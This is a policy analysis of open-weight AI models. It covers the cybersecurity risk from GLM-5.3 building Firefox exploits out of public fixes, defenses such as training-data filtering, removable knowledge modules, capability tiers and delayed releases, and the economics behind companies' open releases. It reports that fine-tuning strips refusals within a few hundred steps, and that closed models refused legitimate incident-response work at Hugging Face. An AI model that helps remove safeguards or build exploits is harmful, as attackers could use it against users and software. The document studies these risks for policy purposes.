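The recent evidence from cybersecurity is more worrying. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a summary of a report from Epoch AI, describes how GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

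The $1,000 doesn't include the preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, partly to build a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Chrome without success, though they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe. None of the companies that served GLM-5.3 to them, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

This is a much bigger step than the one OpenAI measured for gpt-oss. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models still struggled to carry out complex cyber operations from start to finish. A year later, anyone with enough computing power could download a model that had completed one against a browser with 200 million users. Closed models could do this earlier, but their developers could restrict who used them.

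### Whether openness helps defenders more

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says the open letter that Microsoft led in July asserts that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

The letter has a reasonable case in cybersecurity. Defenders can fix the flaws they find, and an update can protect millions of people within days. A browser maker could use GLM-5.3 to test each new version before releasing it, for about the same $1,000 that an attacker would spend. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that GLM-5.3 had found, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27. But Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders must guard against all of them. He also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

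Amodei's main example is from biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. He treats whether a model could give such help as a question for testing, and the trial with novices found no clear sign of it from 2025 models. Still, his point about timing is strong. Giving every vaccine researcher the same model might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of others.

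Supporters of open weights often mention the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms this and adds that the staff worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model on the company's own machines also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. The disclosure doesn't name the providers whose models refused, or mention the compressed NVIDIA version that Brookings described.

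The attackers were closed models, one of them still unreleased according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack. But GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse its requests, and the same trait makes such a model useful to criminals. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

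Closed providers could deal with the problem by approving security teams in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. A registered team might have avoided the refusals, but it would still have had to send its evidence to another company during a crisis.

### Filtering dangerous material out of training

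Since users can train a refusal away, some developers try to stop the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program flagged training documents that contained terms related to biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, including many harmless ones. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

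The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on the targeted biology and equally well on unrelated subjects. This remained true through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Researchers can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps.

This is the best result so far for a safeguard that lasts after release, but it was tested against a modest attack, which used two chips for about 17 hours. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information may not need the model much. None of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood every attack.

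Filtering is also easy to get wrong, and a developer may discover this only after months of expensive training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. They consider it unresolved whether filtering can work for hacking, where harmful and useful skills overlap.

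Moonshot's experience suggests that the overlap is large. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement:

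(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 0.17

Much of the rest probably came from better programming and reasoning, which Moonshot would not want to remove. Shortly before the weights came out, Ament and colleagues wrote that K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like the ones on Firefox. Filtering also weakens the model for security teams that use it for defense.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

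Filtering removes useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method meant to avoid this loss, which researchers at AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM gives the model a small extra set of weights for each sensitive subject. Training on virology, for example, mainly changes the virology weights and often leaves the general ones alone. The developer can later delete the virology weights, and could then publish the reduced model while letting approved laboratories use the complete one.

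The researchers used GRAM to train an 800-million-parameter model with removable parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a part reduced the model's ability in that subject almost as much as never training on it, and further malicious training did not easily restore the ability. Each of the four parts can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model, while filtering the training data would need 16 runs. GRAM also worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels.

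The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 560 times larger. Deletion removed a larger share of the knowledge from bigger models, but they still knew more about the deleted subjects afterward than smaller models did. The researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which any assistant must do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its products and is not sure it ever will. Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information, and deleting part of a model presumably would too.

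### Tiers by capability

If no safeguard reliably lasts, someone has to decide which models are safe enough to publish without one. Toh and Jain propose that an independent body assign models to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| Exploration | Research and development | Checks get stricter as capability rises | Open or restricted |
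| Frontier | The most capable systems, for high-stakes work | Approved organisations, with records of use | Not public |

The body would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, its intended field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier, so a model that was good enough at hacking would go in the top tier even if its developer described it as educational.

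This would protect small open models, including most of those that people can run at home. But it would remove open weights as a check on AI companies at the frontier, where supporters most want one. Its effect over time would depend on how the body defined the frontier. If the top tier covered only the best models of the day, GLM-5.3 would soon drop out of it, and the rule would only delay open release. If the tier started at a fixed level of danger, more models would cross it each year and the best public ones would fall further behind.

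Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also want tiers, but they would base them on evidence that a developer can effectively reduce the risks. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The cautious company then loses business, and attackers only have to wait for its competitor's release.

### Testing before release

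The compulsory tests Amodei wants would deal with this problem if every country took part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too. At present, government assessments can arrive too late to affect a release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after the weights came out.

The framework that Z.ai helped to write recommends that open-weight developers set their warning thresholds at lower levels of capability than closed developers do, because they cannot step in after release. Zhang adds that they should specify the attacker before testing, including skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise a good result is hard to interpret. For example, the trial with 153 novices provides little evidence about a government weapons programme, and it is hard to infer how much a beginner would gain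 from a model using OpenAI's test, which had a budget of millions.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A rule that demanded proof of safety would therefore block every capable model, so regulators would have to decide how much doubt to accept.

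### Delaying the weights

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave partners access first. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control once it released the weights. Casper and colleagues see staged releases like this as a chance to notice unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans.

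Two weeks gives defenders little time. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models were widely available. Open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, which UK AISI also regards as time for defenders to act. An open-weight developer that waited that long would risk being overtaken. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

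A delay helps most with flaws that already exist, because defenders can fix them before attackers get the model. It helps less with software written later. All six Firefox versions that GLM-5.3 broke into came out after Z.ai's two-week delay had ended. Ament and colleagues therefore ask software makers to keep fixes private until they can release them, and to release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to break in.

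## Whether competition pushes closed developers to release open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use it and hands competitors a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. RedMonk reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts at the company's 2025 conference, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." But Amazon published the weights of Ergo at the next year's conference, on December 1, 2026.

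Reversals like this one suggest that competition can force closed developers to release open-weight models. Once a few developers release good ones, customers start to leave closed providers, which may then have to release their own. If this happens reliably, open-weight models will lead to more open-weight models and become a stronger check on closed providers. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have all released open-weight models since 2025 after a period of keeping their models closed. But all three also had other reasons, and some companies released open-weight models before they were under much pressure.

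### Why companies give models away

RedMonk describes open weights as a tactic rather than a business model, so a company that gives a model away has to earn money elsewhere, often from a complement such as chips or cloud services. NVIDIA can pay for developing Nemotron with its profits from the chips that models run on. IBM sells consulting and software to companies that use its small Granite models. RedMonk thinks one reason Alibaba and Google put more effort into models than Amazon and Microsoft did was to bring customers to their clouds.

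A company can also want cheap models because its own products depend on them. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and uses AI throughout its apps. If outsiders improve a free Meta model, Meta can use their improvements, and no supplier can charge it a high price for AI. Lambert lists the desire to make complements cheap among the main reasons investors and big companies support open models.

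Companies that trail the leaders have less to lose by releasing their models openly, since few customers would pay for those models anyway. Publishing can bring them users, attention, recruits and outside programmers who write tools for their models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company lost little by publishing and became more attractive to engineers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that Chinese developers need people to believe they are keeping up with the leaders, because their funding and adoption depend on that belief.

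According to RedMonk, China sees open models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030 and subsidises developers, including through an $8 billion investment fund. American companies don't get the same subsidies, but they can present the release of an open model as an answer to China and hope for favourable rules in return.

Plenty of people want open models, but that doesn't pay for training them. As Interconnects puts it, "Supply is fully dictated by economics."

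### A formula for the decision

A simple formula shows how competition could change a company's decision. Publishing a model pays if:

G > s(1 − q)R + L

G is what the company gains from publishing, such as extra chip sales or cloud customers. R is the revenue it could earn by selling access to the model if no open-weight rivals existed. Rivals' open models have already taken a share q of that revenue, and publishing would cost the company a share s of the rest. L is the expected cost of harm that people do with the published model, including lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation.

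Suppose that R is $100 million a year, s is 0.6, G is $30 million and L is $5 million. These numbers are only an illustration. If there are no open rivals, the cost of publishing in millions of dollars is:

0.6 × (1 − 0) × 100 + 5 = 65

The company would gain only 30, so it keeps the model closed. If rivals' open models have already taken 70% of the revenue, the cost falls to:

0.6 × (1 − 0.7) × 100 + 5 = 23

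Publishing now pays because the gain is still 30 and the company has much less to lose. Its decision changes when open rivals have taken about 58% of the revenue.

A restrictive licence can make a developer willing to publish a model sooner, because the developer keeps more of its own sales if large hosts need its permission to sell access. The table shows the effect of a licence that halves the share of sales the developer loses.

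| Revenue that open rivals have already taken | Cost of publishing under a free licence (s = 0.6) | Cost under a restrictive licence (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| 30% | 47 | 26 |
| 70% | 23 | 14 |

With a gain of 30, the company would publish under the restrictive licence once rivals had taken about 17% of the revenue, instead of 58%. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller too, because fewer people would adopt the model.

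Open rivals take more revenue from some of a company's models than from others. A company's second-best model may compete with several free ones, while no free model can match its best. If open rivals have taken 70% of the weaker model's revenue but only 10% of the stronger one's, publishing costs 23 for the weaker model and 59 for the stronger, so the company should publish only the weaker one. It has little reason to publish a model much worse than the free ones, because hardly anyone would use it. If competition drives these decisions, closed developers should therefore publish models close to the level of the best open ones and keep their best models closed.

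In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued for a similar rule in software, that a company should open its code when it gains more in a related market than it loses in the original one. They thought companies behind the market leader would be the most tempted to do this. Liability matters more for AI than it did for most of the software they had in mind, because an AI model could help a stranger carry out a cyberattack and few of those programs could.

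By the same formula, a company can gain from publishing without any pressure from open rivals. If it could earn only $10 million by selling access, publishing would cost $11 million even with no open rivals, so a gain of $30 million would justify it. If the expected liability were $40 million, no amount of competition would make publishing worthwhile. The best evidence for the effect of competition would therefore come from a company that earns a lot by selling access and publishes a model after open rivals catch up.

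Even then, the capability of the published model would not be enough to show whether competition prompted its release. A developer that cared only about safety might also publish models no better than the existing open ones, since these add little marginal risk. OpenAI applied a standard of this kind before it released gpt-oss. The timing of a release and the company's other interests therefore also matter.

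### OpenAI after DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI comes closest to being a closed developer that competition pushed to release an open model. It depends on selling access to its models, and after GPT-2 it did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority.

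OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, 197 days after R1. The company said the larger version came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, on standard reasoning tests. Artificial Analysis placed it slightly behind the best models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was considerably better. As the formula predicts, OpenAI published a model near the level of its open rivals and kept its best model closed.

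R1 is a better explanation than politics for why OpenAI changed its mind, though politics may have affected how the company presented the release. When gpt-oss came out, Altman said he wanted people around the world to build on American AI based on democratic values. The Trump administration's AI plan had called for more American open models less than two weeks earlier, so the release also pleased the government. But Altman had made his Reddit remark almost six months before the plan. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the company feared losing customers and how much it disliked seeing programmers build on Chinese models.

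Events since then have been less encouraging for the theory. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models' share of companies' traffic on OpenRouter grew from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. If that growth reflected the whole market, OpenAI should have been under much more pressure to release open models than it was in 2025. Yet Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models, which runs to August 2026, lists none from OpenAI after gpt-oss. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so OpenAI's customers may have been much more loyal. OpenAI also earns more than it did in 2025, so it has more to lose by releasing open models.

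OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights a day after Microsoft and others published it, but signing did not commit the company to publishing any model weights. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspects that OpenAI mainly wanted to stop the government from deciding which models companies can offer. The month before, OpenAI had needed to work closely with Washington to release GPT-5.6.

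### Meta's two changes of direction

Meta published its models for years without much pressure from open rivals. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time, when few open-weight models were nearly as good. Zuckerberg wrote that month that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model". Publishing Llama therefore did not hurt Meta's revenue as it would hurt a closed provider's, so R in the formula was close to zero.

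Meta then became more reluctant to release its models' weights. RedMonk found that Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but waited 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1 405B and never released those of Behemoth, the largest model in the Llama 4 family. Llama 4 disappointed many users in 2025, and critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the tests Meta used to promote it. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group.

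That group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. According to *Life After Llama*, it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' main index, placing fourth behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which tied at 57, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 53. Meta put Muse Spark in its own apps and gave selected partners an API preview. RedMonk reports that Meta called the model "not suitable for open sourcing".

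Meta's decision to close its own model is hard to explain by competition from open models, which had already been strong for more than a year. Perhaps Meta hoped to earn more from a model that was nearly as good as the leaders'. That would fit the formula, in which higher potential revenue raises the cost of publishing. But nobody can measure what Meta expected to earn, and the formula has so many unknown quantities that it can be made to fit almost any decision after the fact.

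Meta changed direction again in August. On August 5 it launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights. Five days later it announced Muse Glimmer under a free licence and promised to publish the weights of a version of Spark 1.2. Patience (2026) argues in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that such a quick change looks like a reaction to some outside event. However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg had argued for American open-source AI in *The Wall Street Journal* in July. Meta may therefore have decided on the releases before August 5 and announced them separately.

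Muse Glimmer was about as good as its open rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta compared it with Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models of similar size on about two dozen tests, and it won roughly half. Patience thinks publishing it cost Meta almost nothing in sales, because the company was never going to earn much from a model of this size when people could already use Gemma, Qwen and Mistral's models. This part of Meta's decision therefore fits the formula well.

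Meta did give up some training data by releasing Glimmer, though. Customers of its API could get a steep discount if they let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers, but Meta gets no such data from people who run Glimmer on their own computers. Patience considers this data valuable to a company that wants to build personal agents.

### Muse Spark Open and the model Meta kept

RedMonk noted in its article that Meta had not yet published the promised weights of Spark 1.2. Meta released them on October 15, 66 days after promising them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, and the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is Spark 1.2. Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing it, so it differs slightly from the version on Meta's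 servers. The open model's licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Lambert puts it among the licences that require large hosts to make a separate agreement with the developer, with a threshold of $20 million in revenue.

Meta's best model seems to have stayed closed. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far, but said it was less capable than Muse Wonder, which Meta had released three days earlier. Both statements can be true only if Muse Wonder's weights were not public. The weights were apparently still not public on December 3, when Raschka named Amazon's Ergo as the leading American open-weight model.

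Muse Spark Open was also behind the best Chinese models. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on twelve tests, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Muse Spark Open on all of them. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights two months before Meta released Muse Spark Open's. Amazon had an interest in making Meta's model look weak, and it ran many of the tests itself. But GLM-5.3 also led on an independent leaderboard for automating office work, by 62.2 to 49.7.

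The description "most capable US" model is therefore carefully limited to American models, where Meta could still gain customers. A bank that refuses to use Chinese models won't choose GLM-5.3, even though it is better. Rivals' open models had taken much less of the market among such customers, so Meta could attract many of them by publishing a good American model.

Meta gave a different reason for the release, saying it wanted everyone to have access to the best models. Zuckerberg's August essay also made a long list of requests to the government, including fewer limits on the data that American open models can learn from, legal protection for distillation and no ban on foreign open models. Nolan thinks the commitment to open source gives Meta a political argument for government support. It may also help the company regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short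 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Patience proposes that Meta has another motive for releasing open weights, which is to reach PCs. An AI agent that works on someone's behalf needs access to their files, calendar and screen. Apple and Google give their own software this access on phones but withhold it from other companies' apps. On PCs, makers such as Dell can build Meta's open models into their products. Releasing open weights would therefore make sense for Meta even without competition from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

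Meta probably had all of these motives, and their dates overlap too much to separate them. RedMonk reports that officials raised the possibility of banning Chinese models less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so new competition from China and a new political opportunity at home came at almost the same time.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon has been more direct than Meta about its reasons. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on models and chips. He said customers were increasingly moving their work to open-weight models but had to rely on a few companies, mostly Chinese, for most of it, and that this made them worry about "continuity of supply, security and new regulations". *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta) reports that Matt Wood, another Amazon executive, said there was no competitive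 American open-weight model and that there should be one.

Both men were describing pressure from open rivals, but Amazon wasn't defending large sales of its own models. It already earned money by hosting other companies' models, including Chinese ones and Anthropic's Claude. In *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), analyst Mike Gualtieri points out that Amazon often makes its own version of a service it already sells. He thinks Ergo keeps Amazon in the model market without putting it ahead of anyone.

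Amazon can also profit from a model that it gives away. Fried (2026) explains in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that customers are free to run Ergo anywhere, but Amazon developed it together with its own Trainium chips, which makes Amazon's cloud an especially attractive place to run it. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens there. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on these chips, and a faster version, still in limited preview, produces up to 2,200. According to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), it was unclear how easy Ergo would initially be to run elsewhere.

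Running Ergo outside Amazon's cloud is expensive. Gupta reports that the model's smallest official file is 626 gigabytes, that a suitable server sells for $400,000 to $500,000, and that in one test running the model privately cost about twice Amazon's price. Amazon has also limited competition from other hosts. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that a company whose group has earned more than $20 million in any twelve months needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to Ergo. In the formula, these advantages make Amazon's gain from publishing large and its loss small.

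Ergo fits only half of the prediction, in that it is close to the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Amazon's twelve tests, K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public ones, and Ergo won on all three private ones. Models can't have seen the answers to private tests in training, but Amazon based these on its own work, which may favor its own model. Even so, the two models are close enough to count as a fit.

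But Amazon does not seem to have held back a better model of its own. On its private software engineering test, Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 80.8%. Amazon also hosts products from the companies that made those two better models. It could publish its best model because it would lose few sales of its own.

Other pressures may also have mattered. According to a report cited by The Rundown AI, DeSantis acknowledged that a year had passed since Amazon's last major model release and that customers had been asking awkward questions. Herrera adds that investors doubted the company's AI strategy while it planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026. Wood told Fried that Amazon had started building the system that produced Ergo roughly eleven months before the launch. That would put the start within weeks of Garman's remark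 about not giving models away, but nobody has said whether Amazon planned from the beginning to publish the system's output.

### NVIDIA and Google

NVIDIA needs even less pressure from competing models to release open models, because nearly everyone who trains or runs a model might buy its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that open models improve security, speed up innovation and help countries stay independent. Forlini also points to a commercial reason. OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers of NVIDIA but are trying to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips, and NVIDIA will have more buyers if many other companies run open models.

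This motive explains why NVIDIA publishes models that aren't close to the best open ones. Nemotron 3 Ultra came last among the eight open-weight models on all twelve of Amazon's tests, though several of the others were newer. On the private software engineering test, it passed 4.1% of the tasks, compared with 65.4% for Ergo. NVIDIA also publishes far more of its training data and methods than most developers. This does NVIDIA little harm, because a competitor that uses Nemotron's recipe to train a better model will probably train it on NVIDIA chips.

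Google has more to lose, since it sells access to its Gemini models. It publishes a separate family, Gemma, which it makes by distilling Gemini into smaller models. The first Gemma models came out in February 2024, eleven months before DeepSeek-R1, so R1 can't explain why Google started releasing open models. Google presented Gemma as part of its long history of contributing to open research, but it already faced open competition for small models from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

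Google's open Gemma models have remained much less capable than its closed Gemini models. The Gemma 4 model that Meta used for comparison has 31 billion parameters, so it competes with models that people can run on one graphics card. Interconnects calls Gemma 4 "a wild success". Google gains programmers who know its technology and may later buy its cloud services, while customers who need the best model still have to pay for Gemini.

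Competition may have had a clearer effect on Gemma's licence. Google dropped its own restrictions with Gemma 4 and adopted the Apache 2.0 licence, which many of Alibaba's Qwen models already had. Meta also chose Apache 2.0 for Glimmer, after years of releasing Llama under its own licence. Patience says Meta had never before released a foundation model on such free terms, and he sees the choice as an attempt to win over companies that won't build a product on a model with conditions attached.

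Companies license large models less freely than small ones. Meta put limits on Muse Spark Open, and RedMonk reports that Alibaba gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 a free licence but restricted the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. One explanation, following the formula, is that so many good small models are already free that developers have little revenue to protect by restricting their own. Most people have to rent a large model from a host, so a restrictive licence keeps some of that business for the developer.

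### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic is the main holdout against releasing open models among the leading American AI companies, and has kept even its old Claude models closed. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, cites danger as the reason. The analyst firm RedMonk thinks Anthropic has a clear commercial incentive to oppose open models, but also says the company believes deeply in the dangers.

Anthropic would probably stay closed under the formula even if it cared only about money. It earns nearly all its revenue from its models, and it has no cloud, chip or advertising business that would grow if it gave one away. Its best models are also ahead of every open one, so open rivals have taken little of the revenue those models can earn. A company that expected great harm from publishing would also stay closed, so Anthropic's behaviour does not show which reason matters more.

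Anthropic's old models are a slightly better test. A Claude model from 2024 earns very little now and is less capable than many models already available to download, so publishing it would lose the company few sales and add little risk. Anthropic may think it would gain almost nothing or reveal too much about its methods, or it may not want to set a precedent. RedMonk attributes some of American developers' growing reluctance to publish weights to fear of distillation, but that concern applies less to a model that competitors have already surpassed.

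Competition has not forced Anthropic to release an open model so far. Its revenue kept growing quickly while open models improved, so it has not had to choose between releasing one and losing its business.

### How much competition explains

The six companies' records fit the prediction unevenly.

| Company | Main recent open release | Compared with other open models | Better model of its own that it kept closed |
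|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Slightly behind the best | GPT-5, launched two days later |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Behind GLM-5.3 | Muse Wonder |
| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | Close to the best | None known |
| Google | Gemma 4, 2026 | Competes with other small models | Gemini |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | Far behind the best | None known |
| Anthropic | None | Does not apply | All its models |

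A company's other business best predicts whether it publishes models at all. NVIDIA and Amazon earn money when people run models, and Meta earns money from advertising. These three companies have published much larger models than Google, which has a cloud business but also sells access to Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic depend most on selling access to their models, and they have published one major model between them since 2019. Six companies are too few for a reliable pattern, but competition from open models can't easily explain these differences, because all six faced the same Chinese rivals.

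Competition helps explain when companies release open models and which models they choose to release. OpenAI changed its position within days of R1's success, and Amazon's executives said openly that customers were moving to Chinese open models. Capelouto (2026), in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, reported that several Western companies released models within one week that autumn. By December, according to Fried, American businesses could choose among open-weight models from Amazon, NVIDIA, Meta and start-ups such as Arcee AI and Reflection. Strong Chinese models seem a likely cause of this surge, though the threat of a ban on those models also gave American companies a reason to offer replacements.

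None of the six has provided the strongest evidence of competitive pressure, which would be for a company that depends on selling access to publish a model better than every open one. OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss, but it was slightly behind its open rivals. So far, competition has mostly led companies to publish models about as good as those customers could already get for free. These releases still help customers who want an American supplier or a model without Chinese censorship, but they do little to reduce the lead of the best closed models.

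Each good open release also takes revenue from other developers' closed models, so those developers would lose less revenue by publishing them. In the illustration, a company that would stay closed while open rivals had 50% of the revenue would publish if another release raised the rivals' share to 60%. Several companies could publish in turn this way, until only those with high expected liability or little to gain remained closed. But customers keep moving to newer models, so the pressure lasts only if open developers keep improving theirs. If they stopped, closed developers' new models would have no comparable free rivals, and the developers would have much less reason to publish them.

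## What could end the supply of open models: costs, licences and law

No company or government can take Kimi K3 away from people who have already downloaded it. But if nobody released anything better, K3 would eventually matter as little to closed providers as Meta's 2023 LLaMA does now. New open models will keep coming only while somebody can pay for training and get chips, and governments let people publish and use the models.

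### Who pays for the next model

When a developer publishes a model, other hosts can sell access to it without having paid to train it. Suppose customers spend $500 million a year on an open-weight model. Running it costs $300 million, which leaves $200 million, and the developer spent $150 million on training. If the developer made all the sales, it would come out $50 million ahead. If other hosts made 70% of them, the developer's result in millions of dollars would be:

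(0.3 × 200) − 150 = −90

The hosts would share the other $140 million. If they paid the developer 20% of their $350 million in sales, its loss would shrink to $20 million. These figures are invented, but they show why hosting is a problem for developers even when it is good for customers. Competition between hosts also lowers prices, which leaves less money for training.

So far, investors have covered much of the cost. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported in April that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million and that its last two funding rounds had raised more than $1.2 billion. K3 has probably increased that revenue a lot. But each leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Moonshot has to keep developing new ones.

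Investors had a reason to accept this. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* recounts that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company switched to open weights to get noticed. Moonshot also had so few machines that it paused new sign-ups when K3 came out, and openness let other companies serve the customers it could not. But a famous company gains less from publicity than an unknown one, and Moonshot is now heading towards a stock market listing.

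### Alibaba's closed flagship and DeepSeek's price rise

Alibaba has already pulled back from open releases. On November 16, 2026, it launched Qwen4-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, without publishing the weights. Customers must use Alibaba's apps or its API, which costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

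This was a smaller change than it looks, because Alibaba had opened its top line only once, three months earlier. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean programmers' forum, points out that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first Max model with open weights. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models, which fits the prediction that companies keep their best models closed and give away those that face free rivals.

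When one company stops releasing open models, the supply suffers little as long as another company publishes one that is as good. Customers who wanted to run Qwen4-Max on their own servers, for example, could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Stan reports that Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, compared with 48.5 for Qwen4-Max.

Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, worries that the others will follow. He compares open models to generic drugs, which force drug companies to cut the price of old treatments and compete on new ones. Without open models, he argues, a handful of developers could charge far more, and he says he would pay ten times today's prices. His evidence that developers were closing up was that Meta had stopped publishing weights and Alibaba was withholding more of its models. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open, and Alibaba has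 released some models and withheld others, so a trend drawn from a few companies' latest decisions can go out of date within months.

DeepSeek kept its weights open but became much more expensive. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, gives the prices for a million output tokens before and after August 16:

| Model | Old price | New price, off-peak | New price, peak |
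|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

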